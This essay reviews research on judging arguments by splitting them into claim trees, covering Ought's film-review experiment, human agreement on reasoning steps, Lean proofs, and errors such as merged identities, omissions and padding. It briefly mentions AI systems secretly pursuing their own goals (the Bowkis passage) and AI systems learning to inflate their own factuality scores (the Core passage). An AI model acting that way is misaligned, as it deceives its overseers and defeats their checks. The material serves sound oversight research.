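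To judge a step, a judge has to accept the smaller claims, even doubtful ones, and look for a way the larger claim could still be false, whereas checking a fact means comparing a claim with a source. The answer often depends on something the argument doesn't mention. The upper step in Dana's tree fails if higher train fares cancel out the lower rent, but the tree doesn't mention fares, so the judge has to think of them unprompted.

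### Ought's film-review experiment

An expert at Ought read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a root claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then built the best case for the claim, even when it was false, and a second expert chose quotations to undermine each step. There were 51 of these argument trees, each in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim. At depth 1, quotations supported the root claim directly. At depth 2, subclaims supported the root claim, and quotations supported each subclaim.

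Each judge saw a single step with its rebuttals, but never the review, and gave a probability from 0% to 100%. For the top step of a depth-2 tree, they estimated how likely the root claim was to be true, assuming all the subclaims were true. Ought collected 2,722 judgements and analysed the 49 trees in which at least four people judged each step. The root claim was true in 24 of these trees and false in 25. The depth-2 versions contained 207 steps, or about four per tree.

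Without evidence, the judges did no better than chance. Their median probability was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose between "true" and "false", they chose correctly for 20 of the 51 claims. So any success at the other depths must have come from the arguments, not from what the judges already knew about the films.

Ought combined the judges' probabilities for a step by taking a chosen percentile, and accepted the step if the result was above a threshold. For example, if four judges answer 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, which is below a threshold of 23%, so the step is rejected. Under the weakest-link rule, one rejected step was enough to reject the whole tree.

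Ought cared most about not accepting false claims, so it looked for settings that kept precision (the share of accepted claims that are true) above 80% and then maximized recall (the share of true claims that are accepted). The counts for depths 0 and 1 cover all 51 trees.

| What judges saw | Percentile, threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
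| Root claim only (depth 0) | 72nd, 59% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Quotations (depth 1) | 30th, 69% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Subclaims and quotations (depth 2) | 1st, 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

These figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. The effect can be large. In the top row, judges with no evidence reached perfect precision because the rule accepted only two claims and both happened to be true.

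The depth-2 setting is also very strict. Each tree had about 32 judgements, and the 1st percentile is almost the same as the lowest of them, so a single judge who gave a step much less than 23% could get the whole tree rejected. Such a rule seldom accepts a false claim, but it rejected 14 of the 24 true ones.

Less extreme settings gave much weaker results. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, precision fell to 0.60, recall was 0.50 and accuracy was 0.59. With the median and a threshold of 75%, precision was again 0.60, while recall fell to 0.25 and accuracy to 0.55. About 49% of the root claims were true, so accepting trees at random would give a precision of about 0.49, and rejecting every tree would give an accuracy of 0.51.

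The results were this sensitive because judges gave very different probabilities for the same step. They also tended to believe what they read. For most steps, the average probability was above 50%, even when the expert considered the claim false. The judges all confidently accepted certain true claims, but they never agreed as strongly in rejecting a false one.

Low judgements were still somewhat informative. Nine of the trees with false root claims had a step whose 25th percentile judgement was below 25%, compared with one of the trees with true root claims. So when several judges strongly doubt a step, something is probably wrong with the argument. But the absence of such doubt doesn't show that an argument is sound, since many trees with false root claims had no step that judges doubted this much.

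The experiment can't show whether deeper trees help. Ought found no clear difference between depths 1 and 2, and some judges at depth 2 had more text to read. Ought's staff wrote both the claims and the trees, knowing what the experiment was for, and they chose claims that stayed close to the text of the review. Arguments that rely on larger inferences might be harder to judge. Unclear instructions may also explain some of the disagreement, in which case better training would reduce it.

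### Noticing what is missing

To understand the mistakes, Ought read through the trees that judges got wrong when it used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. They had accepted nine trees with false root claims. In eight of these, they overlooked the absence of key evidence. One of the eight looked roughly like this:

```
The reviewer is glad that the film's political message spread
worldwide although China banned the film.
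├── The reviewer stresses the film's political view of Chinese history.
├── The reviewer stresses the film's criticism of Chinese Communism.
├── The reviewer describes the political controversy it caused.
└── The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.
```

All four subclaims can be true while the root claim is false. The reviewer was excited that the film was spreading, but the reason was its artistic treatment of history, not its politics. A judge who checks the elements of the root claim one by one will find them all somewhere below it, including the politics, the ban, the worldwide audience and the reviewer's pleasure. But the tree contains no evidence that the politics caused the pleasure.

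The second expert couldn't point this out, because rebuttals had to be quotations from the review, and a reviewer has no reason to write that he isn't pleased about something. Ought suggests letting experts write rebuttals in their own words. That would probably have helped here, since the expert could have exposed the problem with one sentence about the missing link.

A careful judge could have rejected the tree about China by reading only the step, but another tree looked reasonable to anyone who hadn't read the review. Its root claim described a group of characters as high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of whom had graduated from college. The clues were scattered across the review, which could be up to 5,000 characters long, while each judge saw about 200 characters of rebuttal.

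Hiding context can also lead judges to reject true claims. Judges rejected 12 trees with true root claims, and in six of them the evidence was too indirect to fit into a small tree. For example, a reviewer may convey that a film is good by describing several scenes at length, even though no single sentence would persuade someone who read it alone. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight of the 12 rejections.

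Missing evidence is hard to notice even when people can see the whole argument. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 online workers to each read one AI-written explanation of a moral judgement about a picture and a short text, then decide whether the reasoning contained an error. In some explanations, the researchers had removed a premise or an inference, added a contradiction, or invented a detail.

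| Explanation | Workers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| Something missing | 39.4% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |

When there was no error, 15.5% of workers still reported one. Omissions raised that figure by 24 points, while contradictions and inventions each raised it by more than 50. Contradictions and inventions appear in the text, so readers can point to them. Some workers may also have noticed an omission but thought the missing premise was too obvious to state, since people often leave out obvious premises in conversation. Workers reported errors more often in explanations with cautious wording (50.4%) than in those with confident wording (40.5%).

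AI models had the same weakness, but their instructions made a large difference. With a general question about errors, a model detected 31% of the omissions. With a prompt that listed the types of error, it detected 79% without raising more false alarms. A prompt focused entirely on omissions increased detection to 90%, but the model then found fault with half of the sound explanations. Park and colleagues didn't try these prompts on people. That experiment would be easy to run, because a claim-tree interface could show each judge a question about what else would have to be true for the step to hold.

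### Combining facts that are already there

People do much better when no information is missing. In *Multi-Hop Question Answering*, Su, Cardie and Healey (2025) separately tested the skills needed to answer questions that require several facts. For example, to find out where the 40th US president was born, a person must first find out who he was. They analysed answers from 39 online workers, who answered about six questions per task.

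| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Combine given facts into a final answer | 97.3% |
| Answer a question that requires one fact | 84.1% |
| Answer a question that requires several facts | 80.2% |
| Split a complex question into simple ones | 78.2% |
| Recognise whether a question requires one fact or several | 67.9% |

The 97.3% figure is the best evidence that people can judge some steps in isolation. For this task, the workers saw only the question, the simpler questions and their answers, not the source text, and they took about nine seconds each time. But the researchers always supplied every fact the workers needed, so the workers didn't have to judge whether any were missing.

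Recognising that a question requires more than one fact is closer to noticing a gap in an argument. The workers scored only 67.9% on that task, where guessing would give 50%, even though they had just practised with both kinds of question in four tasks. When they split questions themselves, their most common mistake was to list the facts needed but leave out the final question that connects them, such as which of two dates is earlier.

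### How far do people agree about steps?

Later studies asked people to mark errors in AI-written reasoning. They mostly let each judge see the whole chain of reasoning, so they show how much judges still disagree when they have the context, but they don't repeat Ought's test.

In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) had five people judge each step in answers to general-knowledge questions. They made judging facts and judging inferences separate tasks, because the two ways of thinking can interfere with each other. People judging a fact saw the claim and a Wikipedia passage. People judging an inference saw all the earlier steps and assumed that any outside facts were correct. If an answer gives a wrong population for Texas and then correctly concludes from it that Texas is larger than California, the inference still counts as valid.

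Judges agreed almost as much about inferences as about facts, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46 for inferences and 0.49 for facts. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because judges had four labels to choose from for a fact and two for an inference, and only the judges of inferences could see the whole chain. Jacovi and colleagues showed them the chain because checking an inference may require noticing that information is missing from the reasoning as a whole.

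In 18% of the answers, at least one step had no label that three of the five judges agreed on. The researchers examined 52 such steps and noted possible causes, sometimes more than one per step. These included calculations or units in 42% of the steps, unclear references or standards in 31%, and an invalid earlier step in 29%. Clearer wording could fix some of these problems even if the judges got no better at logic. In *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024), agreement between judges varied widely even on whether the calculations in a step were correct.

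Mathematics should be the easiest case, because every step is either valid or not. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recruited people with doctoral-level training in mathematics to find the first error in AI-written solutions. Three experts checked each solution. If they didn't all agree, the researchers added up to two more, one at a time, until three gave the same answer. They discarded the solution if no three did. The table shows how often the first three all agreed on the solutions that remained.

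| Source of the problems | Solutions with an error | Solutions without an error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (primary-school level) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competitions) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 47.8% | 80.1% |

The researchers discarded about 30% of all solutions, so these figures overstate agreement. The first three experts agreed on only about 46% of all solutions, including the discarded ones. This standard is strict because experts who all reject a solution but blame different steps count as disagreeing. For a claim tree, which step they blame matters less if a single bad step is enough to reject the argument.

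The researchers also had to give the experts reference solutions, because the experts hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem themselves, even though they only had to find errors. Few real arguments come with a reference solution. Grading is also very slow for more difficult mathematics. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), annotators took an average of 90 minutes to grade one AI-written solution step by step, and each review of their work took another 63 minutes.

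Checking steps is still worthwhile, because a right answer is poor evidence of sound reasoning. In ProcessBench, 3.5% of the primary-school solutions with a correct final answer contained a wrong step, compared with 51.8% for Omni-MATH. The solutions came from open models released in 2024, so newer systems may well have lower rates.

Some disagreement about steps arises because studies use different rules for judging them. Suppose a solution states that 1 + 1 = 3 and then concludes that doubling the result gives 6. Ought's judges would have had to accept the conclusion because it follows from the premise. The instructions for Hard2Verify require annotators to reject it because it depends on an error. Jacovi and colleagues leave the status of an inference undefined if it comes after an invalid one, and Zheng and colleagues avoid the question by stopping at the first error. Only Ought's rule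 lets someone judge a step without knowing whether the earlier ones are correct. *Verify to Amplify* (2026), a theoretical paper on training AI systems to check reasoning, also assumes that each step can be checked locally, but its definition of "local" includes the problem and all the preceding steps.

Some of the best data outside mathematics come from *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argue for both the right and the wrong answer to specialist questions. At least two experts then flagged every sentence they considered illogical, untrue, misleading or otherwise seriously wrong. Two doctors agreed on 80% of 2,383 sentences about surgery, and two experts in Lojban, an invented language with a formal grammar, agreed on 84% of 1,938 sentences. Fleiss' kappa is 0.56 for surgery and 0.65 for Lojban.

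These kappas are moderate, although the experts could read the whole argument and look things up. Lojban's formal grammar didn't settle every disagreement. One of the Lojban experts argued that 18 of the 48 questions had no correct answer, and the other replied that the Lojban community is divided over the rule in question. The figures also combine false facts with bad inferences, so they don't show which caused more disagreement.

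Two judges who reject the same argument may have found different problems with it. In another part of the dataset, programmers read explanations of why a piece of code did or didn't work. They correctly judged whether the explanation reached the right verdict about 92% of the time. When the verdict was wrong, their account of the problem matched the answer key in only 60% of cases. When the explanation reached the right verdict for a bad reason, the match rate fell to 26%. An AI model scored the matches, and an explanation can have several flaws, so some of the mismatches were probably valid objections. But a judge who rejects a bad step for a bad reason still counts as correct in accuracy figures such as Ought's, and may misjudge the next step.

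### Steps that remain matters of judgement

Better instructions and more context won't resolve every disagreement. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes this argument about plans to let AI agents research the safety of their successors. The paper distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Experts reliably agree on what counts as success in a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, but reasonable experts may disagree about a fuzzy one, such as deciding what a research paper implies.

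People do some fuzzy tasks well. For example, they can't easily define what makes a picture show a bus, but they recognise a bus when they see one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed. Splitting such a task into smaller ones may leave some that are just as fuzzy. In their example, researchers want to know whether a new AI system is secretly pursuing a goal of its own. One piece of evidence is an experiment on a "model organism", an AI system that someone has deliberately given a flaw in order to study it. Someone has to judge how relevant that experiment is to the new system. If they get this wrong, any safety assessment that relies on the experiment may be wrong too.

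According to Bowkis and colleagues, proposals such as debate assume that one person can give a clear and correct verdict on every small question. They expect experts to still disagree about some of these small questions when the research question is hard. They see combining evidence that shares assumptions as a separate difficulty. They think splitting a question still helps as long as each smaller question is easier to judge correctly than the original, but they consider it an open question how often this is true in AI safety research.

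This condition is sensible because it doesn't require experts to agree on everything. Researchers could test it by giving people both the whole question and its parts. Ought's experiment can't show whether it holds, because judges saw either one step or no evidence, and the verdict of an expert who had read the whole review counted as correct by definition. Su and colleagues came closer to such a test. Their workers answered 84.1% of the single-fact questions correctly and 80.2% of the full questions, so the pieces were only slightly easier. Those questions all had definite answers, and the gap could be larger or smaller for questions of judgement.

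The tree about China probably passes the test. Someone who notices the missing link can reject the step in seconds, but would have to read the review to find out what the reviewer admired. Dana's upper step may not pass, because comparing two flats mostly consists of listing every cost that differs between them. Judging that step is therefore nearly as hard as answering the original question.

### Steps that software can check

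In formal proof, people don't have to judge the steps. A mathematician or an AI model writes the statement and its proof in a language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the definitions and earlier results by fixed rules. Lean's chief architect, de Moura, notes in *Lean* (2026) that other people can export a proof and check it independently. This eases what the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where nobody can personally verify every result.

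A proof with a missing premise fails the kernel's check. If someone formalised Dana's argument, Lean would reject the upper step until they added another premise, for example that all other monthly costs are the same. That premise would then become a leaf, which Dana could read and recognise as false.

In August 2026, OpenAI published proofs of ten results on problems where, Willison (2026) reports, the main result had seen no progress for at least a decade. The proofs filled 249 pages, and each came with a Lean proof that anyone can rerun, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). A reader who doubts a result doesn't need to follow the argument, only to check that the formal statement and the definitions it uses match what the mathematicians meant. In OpenAI's much larger October release, most results had no complete Lean proof when Leech and colleagues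 counted them, so people or other software had to judge the steps.

Checking the statement is a much smaller job than checking the proof, but it requires care. Suppose someone wants to state that two natural numbers $a$ and $b$ differ by at most 5, and writes $a - b \leq 5$. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 1 − 100 equals 0, and the numbers 1 and 100 satisfy the statement. The kernel would accept a valid proof even though the statement isn't the one the person intended. Only a person who knows both the intended meaning and Lean's conventions would notice the mistake.

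People can't formalise most natural-language arguments this way, because the terms have no exact definitions. To formalise the tree about China, someone would have to define what it means for a reviewer to be glad about a film's political message. Lean could then check whether the subclaims imply the root claim under that definition. But people would still have to decide whether the definition is right, which may be as hard as judging the original step.

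## Which errors disappear when a text is split?

Some errors are not in any single claim, so a judge who assesses every claim correctly can still approve a text that is false or misleading. A text may mix facts about two people or rely on documents that don't fit together. It may put true events in a misleading order, leave out the most important fact, or surround a few mistakes with trivial truths. Researchers have proposed fixes for all of these, mostly by giving the checker back some of the context that splitting removed. They usually tested the fixes with AI models as judges, so there is less evidence about what people would notice.

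### Facts about two people with one name

Suppose two flats are for rent on Mill Road. One is £150 cheaper than the Park Street flat, and the other has a new boiler. If Dana's friend says "the Mill Road flat" has both advantages, a judge who checks each claim separately can find a listing that supports it, but neither flat has both.

Chiang and Lee found this error in AI-written biographies. One described a Dick Hanley who was born in 1936 and died in 1970, but the birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to a man known for American football. Wikipedia supports each claim separately, so the biography scores 100% on FActScore even though no such person existed.

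D-FActScore, their alternative, keeps the atomic claims but restricts the evidence for each one. The checker first groups the claims that a reader with no other knowledge would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best matches each group and uses only that page to check the group's claims:

$$\text{D-FActScore}(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{i} \sum_{a \in A_{y,i}} \mathbb{I}[a \text{ is supported by } C_i]$$

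Here $A_{y,i}$ is the $i$-th group of claims in text $y$, and $C_i$ is the page matched to that group. If a biography has ten claims in one group and the best-matching page supports seven, the biography scores 70%, even if other people's pages support the remaining three.

To test this, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 people on average. They gave AI systems five Wikipedia passages about a name and asked for a biography. Freelancers then checked 100 biographies from each of three systems.

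| System | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader could tell apart | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Llama's biographies read as if they were about one person but often combined facts about two or more people. Llama still scores higher than Tulu on FActScore, because it copied more sentences from the passages and so got individual claims right. D-FActScore ranks Tulu above Llama. ChatGPT usually made it clear that several people shared the name. All three systems date from 2023 or earlier, so current ones may make this mistake much less often.

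When a language model did the grouping and checking, the three systems ranked in the same order, but their scores fell less than when people did it. Llama's score fell by 8.9 points instead of 16.4, so the automatic version seems to miss almost half of what people caught.

Decontextualisation can also expose a text that merges two people, as long as the rewritten claim includes a detail that separates them. For example, "Dick Hanley, the swimmer, died in 1970" would fail the check. Both approaches need sources that are sorted by person, which Wikipedia provides and the open web often doesn't. D-FActScore also gives partial credit, so a biography that scores 70% may still describe someone who never existed.

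### Documents that don't fit together

Dana's friend might also say, "The council inspected the Mill Road flat in May and found no damp." One document shows that the council inspected the flat for fire safety in May. Another shows that a private surveyor found no damp a year earlier. A judge who checks separately who inspected the flat, when they did it and what they found will find support for each part, but neither document supports the whole claim.

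*The Warrant Gap* calls this "patchwork", one of several ways that evidence can fail to justify a claim. The examples below apply the paper's categories to the friend's claim.

| Failure | Problem with the evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | It concerns the wrong person, thing or event | The council inspected the flat next door |
| Predicate | It concerns the right thing but the wrong property, action, amount or time | The council found no fire hazards |
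| Aggregation | It supports the parts but not the combination | The council's fire inspection and the surveyor's damp report |
| Undercutter | Context or an omitted fact defeats it | The inspector couldn't get into the bathroom |
| Unable | It is missing or unusable | The checker quotes nothing |

The researchers first tested a fixed split of each claim into who, what, when, where, why and how. A language model chose the questions that applied to the claim, quoted evidence for each one, and combined the results into a verdict. They ran three small open models on four sets of claims and compared the verdicts with those from checking each claim whole. They then had the model check the evidence again with the full claim in view. They also tried splitting each claim into as many atomic claims as it needed.

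The table shows accuracy in the two cases where the rigid split did most damage and the one where the flexible split did.

| Model and claims | Whole claim | Rigid split | Rigid split, then re-check | Flexible split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B on FEVER | 88.7% | 61.1% | 78.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-4B on FEVER | 88.2% | 64.6% | 84.5% | 87.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B on DP | 67.4% | 51.4% | 53.8% | 60.0% |

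The rigid split reduced accuracy in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 27.6 points. Re-checking against the full claim recovered 53.2% of the lost accuracy, but the share ranged from about 77% for Qwen to 21% for Llama. The flexible split never lost more than 7.4 points and was more accurate than checking the whole claim in 6 of the 12. Most of the loss therefore came from the way claims were split rather than from splitting itself.

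However, patchwork can't explain the largest losses, which were on FEVER. Each FEVER claim came with a single sentence of evidence, so there were no separate documents to combine. The researchers blame the rigid format, which splits a short claim into fragments too vague to judge.

To repair patchwork, the researchers added a program that compares the full claim with every three-sentence passage in the evidence. It can withdraw a "supported" verdict if no passage comes close to supporting the whole claim, or if one strongly contradicts it. The researchers measured the share of "supported" verdicts that rested on quotations implying the claim, as judged by another language program. With Qwen3-4B on 5PILS, a dataset where patchwork can occur, this share rose from 55.5% to 77.5%. Accuracy stayed at 73.9% because the added program corrected 71 wrong verdicts and made 71 correct ones wrong.

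The share of well-founded verdicts rose in 10 of the 12 combinations, but only three of the gains in accuracy were statistically significant, all on datasets with a single piece of evidence per claim. So there is fair evidence that the repair improves the quotations, but not that it makes verdicts more accurate where patchwork is a risk. The researchers also had no human judgements of the quotations on those datasets.

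Re-checking can even weaken the evidence behind the verdicts. When the researchers added it to the flexible split, accuracy rose in nine combinations, but the share of well-founded verdicts fell in eleven. With the full claim in view, the models accepted more claims, including some that their quotations didn't support.

### Order, cause, contrast and hedges

"The tenant moved out and the landlord changed the locks" describes an ordinary end to a tenancy. "The landlord changed the locks and the tenant moved out" sounds like an eviction. Both sentences split into the same two claims, so the order of events is lost.

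*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a test built from errors of this kind. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she then goes out with John. If the outing is told first, the same events suggest that it provoked the violence.

They started with 1,303 accurate summaries of books and television episodes. A language model listed the events in each summary, and a program shuffled them by a set amount. The model then wrote a new account one event at a time, with the instruction that each event happened after the previous ones. The amount of shuffling is the share of event pairs in the wrong order:

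$$\text{ShuffleD} = \frac{\text{pairs in the wrong order}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Five events form ten pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events puts 10% of the pairs in the wrong order. That falls within the hardest of the test's four levels. At the easiest level, 80% to 90% of the pairs are in the wrong order.

The researchers measured how often each checking method gave an accurate summary a higher score than a false one. A method that guessed would do so 50% of the time.

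| Method | What it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Atomic claims | 50.5% |
| AlignScore | Sentences | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole text | 64.2% |
| DoveScore | Atomic claims and the order of events | 65.3% |

FActScore does no better than guessing because the accurate and false accounts contain almost the same claims. This shows that the method can't detect the error, but not that the error is common, since a language model was asked to write every false account. Zheng and colleagues also didn't ask people to spot the false accounts. Annotators checked 200 of these accounts and confirmed that nearly all kept the original's events but changed its meaning.

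DoveScore, their repair, separates events from descriptions such as "octopuses have three hearts", whose order doesn't matter. It checks every claim against the source, then compares the order of the correct events in the text with their order in the source:

$$\text{DoveScore} = \alpha \cdot S_E \cdot S_{EO} + (1 - \alpha) \cdot S_D$$

$S_E$ and $S_D$ are the shares of events and descriptions that the source supports, $S_{EO}$ is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order, and $\alpha$ is the share of claims that are events. Suppose a text contains eight events and two descriptions, all supported by the source, but 40% of the event pairs are in the wrong order. It scores 0.8 × 1 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68, whereas FActScore would give it 1.

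FActScore, DoveScore and the whole-text check all used the same language model, so the loss of almost 14 points came from splitting the text. Tracking the order of events recovered those points and added about one more. DoveScore also shows which claim or which part of the score is at fault, which a single rating of the whole text doesn't. At the hardest level, however, DoveScore got 57.9%, slightly below the whole-text check.

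Tracking the order of events also can't test whether a stated cause is right. Chiang and Lee give an example that their own method would miss, in which Tokyo has a population of about 14 million because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, and there are no events to put in order. Splitting can also remove contrast. "The flat is damp but cheap" is a recommendation and "The flat is cheap but damp" is a warning, but both split into the same two claims. A splitter can keep a hedge such as "probably" inside a claim, but if it drops the hedge, DoveScore has no component that would detect the loss.

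### What the text leaves out

If a text leaves out an important fact, no leaf represents it, and every leaf may still be true. For example, a politician who raised the national debt by 20% and then cut it by 15% in the same term could truthfully boast of the cut without mentioning the rise. A debt of 100 would have gone up to 120 and then down to 102, still higher than at the start.

Tang, Wang and Tung (2025), in *The Missing Parts*, define a half-truth as an accurate claim that omits information which would make its implied conclusion much less plausible. They built a dataset of about 15,000 political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact and counted those rated "Mostly True" or "Half True" as half-truths. Their method, TRACER, re-examines the verdict of an ordinary fact-checking program.

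One claim that TRACER checked was that utility bills were higher "under the Obama economy". A checker that splits claims into smaller ones had labelled it true because bills had risen. TRACER looks for relevant evidence that the claim leaves out and infers what the speaker wants people to conclude, here that Obama's policies were to blame. It lists the assumptions behind that conclusion and checks, for each one, whether the conclusion would still hold if it were false. It then searches the left-out evidence for anything that bears on the assumptions the conclusion depends on. It found that prices had risen faster under George W. Bush, and changed the label to half-true.

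The test set contained 406 half-truths among 2,000 claims.

| Method | Half-truths found | "Half-true" verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| ProgramFC, which splits the check into sub-tasks | 6.9% | 18.2% |
| QACheck, which asks smaller questions | 54.4% | 24.3% |
| HiSS, which splits the claim into smaller claims | 37.9% | 53.7% |
| HiSS with TRACER | 66.8% | 55.3% |
| Step-by-step reasoning without a set split | 63.8% | 45.0% |
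| Step-by-step reasoning with TRACER | 79.3% | 48.5% |

All three splitting methods found fewer half-truths than step-by-step reasoning did, though the comparison isn't entirely fair because HiSS ran on a different language model. QACheck found over half of the half-truths, but it labelled so many claims half-true that it was right barely more often than the 20% expected by chance. The effect of adding TRACER is clearer because the rest of the method stayed the same. HiSS with TRACER found about 271 half-truths instead of 154, but also wrongly labelled about 219 other claims half-true.

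TRACER had an advantage that a real checker would lack, because its evidence came from PolitiFact's own articles, in which a journalist had already worked out what was missing. *Debating the Unspoken* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed this advantage by making the program search a collection of 41,952 documents. In its method, RADAR, one AI model plays a politician who makes the best case for the claim, another plays a scientist who looks for missing context, and a third acts as the judge.

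They scored methods by F1, which combines the two measures in the table above into one score out of 100. On half-truths, RADAR scored 56.5 and a single model using the same documents scored 41.5. In one example, a claim that Wladimir Klitschko had auctioned his Olympic medal for the children of Ukraine left out the date, 2012. The single model classified the claim as true, and a debate between an advocate and a critic led to the same verdict. The scientist in RADAR objected that readers would connect the sale with the 2022 war, and the judge rated the claim half-true.

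RADAR did much worse on AVeriTeC, another set of real claims, where it scored 23.8 on the comparable label. It also sometimes labeled true claims as half-truths because its debates raised minor objections to them. Almost any claim leaves something out, so a checker that looks for omissions needs a way to tell which ones matter.

People also have trouble with omissions, as Ought's judges did when their trees lacked key evidence. *Fault trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) studied this with diagrams that sort the ways a system could fail into categories. People were quite insensitive to what was missing from a tree. Adding detail to the whole tree or to some of its branches changed their perceptions only slightly.

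A judge who receives a neat list of leaf claims may not notice that one is missing, much as someone reading a fault tree may not notice a missing branch. Suppose a surveyor gives Dana a diagram of possible faults in the Mill Road flat that covers damp, wiring and the roof. If it leaves out subsidence, she may check every branch and conclude that the building is sound. An experiment could test this with arguments by removing a branch from some judges' claim trees and comparing their verdicts on the root claim with those of judges who saw the full tree.

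### True claims that add nothing

Padding a text raises any score based on its share of supported claims. If a source supports four of a text's ten claims, the text scores 40%. Adding ten obvious truths, such as "Mill Road is a road", raises the score to 70% without correcting any of the six unsupported claims. Repeating one supported claim ten more times would have the same effect.

*Core* (2024) shows that popular methods which split a text and check its claims often give high scores to obvious or repetitive text. It adds a filter between splitting and scoring that selects informative claims that don't duplicate each other. The paper reports that several scoring methods became harder to inflate with the filter in place, and recommends it especially where an AI system can learn to raise its own score.

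The filter makes little difference on ordinary AI-written biographies. Wanner and colleagues applied it to claims from several ways of splitting and decontextualising text, and it left between 19 and 25 claims per biography on average. Most FActScores changed by less than two percent, but the score for adding context before splitting, which repeats background facts, fell by almost four percent.

Padding can influence people even without a formula. In the fault-tree experiments, people considered a branch more important when the researchers presented it as two branches. Dana might likewise give more weight to a low rent if her friend lists "The rent is low" and "The monthly payment is small" as two reasons. Core's filter should catch this repetition, but informative facts can also be padding. "The flat was built in 1931" is specific and appears only once, but it is irrelevant to whether the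 flat is cheaper.

### What the repairs miss

TriQua, the method that attaches details to a core claim as separate qualifiers, addresses two of these problems. Liu and colleagues allow qualifiers for causes and sequences as well as times and places, so "The landlord cut the rent in January because the flat was empty" gets one qualifier for the month and another for the reason. TriQua also counts repeated parts only once. If a sentence says Ronaldo won two trophies while playing for Corinthians, splitting may attach the club to both trophies, but the score counts the club once.

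Splitting a sentence into a core claim and its qualifiers preserves more than a list of bare claims does, but in an argument the qualifier may be the point being argued. If the flat wasn't empty and the landlord cut the rent because of a leaking roof, the sentence still scores two thirds. "Probably because the flat was empty" is also awkward to represent, because qualifiers can modify only the core claim and not each other. The model would have to write "probably because" as a single label, or "probably" would apply to the rent cut instead of the reason for it.

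Liu and colleagues found that TriQua's scores for 157 ChatGPT biographies differed from human scores by about 8 points on average, compared with about 9 for VeriScore. But the human scores came from FActScore's labels, so a method could match them perfectly and still miss merged identities, false causes and every omission. The result therefore supports using TriQua to score biographies but can't show that it detects concealed errors.

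| Concealed error | Repair | What the repair still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Merged identities | D-FActScore | People whom the sources don't keep apart |
| Patchwork support | Checking passages against the full claim | Evidence that the first step didn't extract |
| Lost order | DoveScore | Small changes of order, in most cases |
| Lost cause | TriQua, in part | Doubt about the cause, and how much the cause matters |
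| Lost contrast | None | All of it |
| Omission | TRACER and RADAR | Facts that are not in the evidence |
| Padding | Core, and TriQua for repetition | Informative claims that are irrelevant |

The repair for merged identities is the most convincing, because people did the checking and the scores changed in the expected direction. Core's filter is a sensible precaution against padding. The repair for patchwork can also cause harm, because the evidence for a sound claim may be spread over several documents. For example, Dana needs two listings to confirm that Mill Road is cheaper than Park Street, and neither would support the comparison alone.

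None of these methods restores contrast, and they can catch an omission only if someone has written the missing fact down and the search finds it. If the last tenant left the Mill Road flat because of noise from upstairs and never told the agency, a checker could confirm everything in the listing and still miss the noise. To find out about it, Dana would have to think to ask why the flat was empty.

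## How should verdicts on the pieces be combined?

The right rule depends on how the pieces support the root claim. If the root claim needs every piece, one false piece can make the argument fail, and averaging the verdicts will hide it. If the pieces are separate reasons for the same conclusion, the argument can still hold when one of them is false. But several reasons may depend on the same unstated assumption and fail together if it is wrong.

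### Three rules for one argument

Suppose Dana has looked at the listings and thinks there is a 95% chance that the Mill Road rent is £150 lower, a 90% chance that the flats have the same floor area, and a 60% chance that they have the same energy rating, because one certificate is out of date. Suppose also, for now, that both steps hold.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | The lowest of the three | 60% |
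| Average | (95% + 90% + 60%) / 3 | 82% |
| Product | 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60 | 51% |

The product is the probability that all three leaves are true, if Dana's doubts are independent. The weakest link is an upper limit on that probability, since three claims can't all be true more often than the least likely one is. The average is instead the share of the leaves that Dana should expect to be true.

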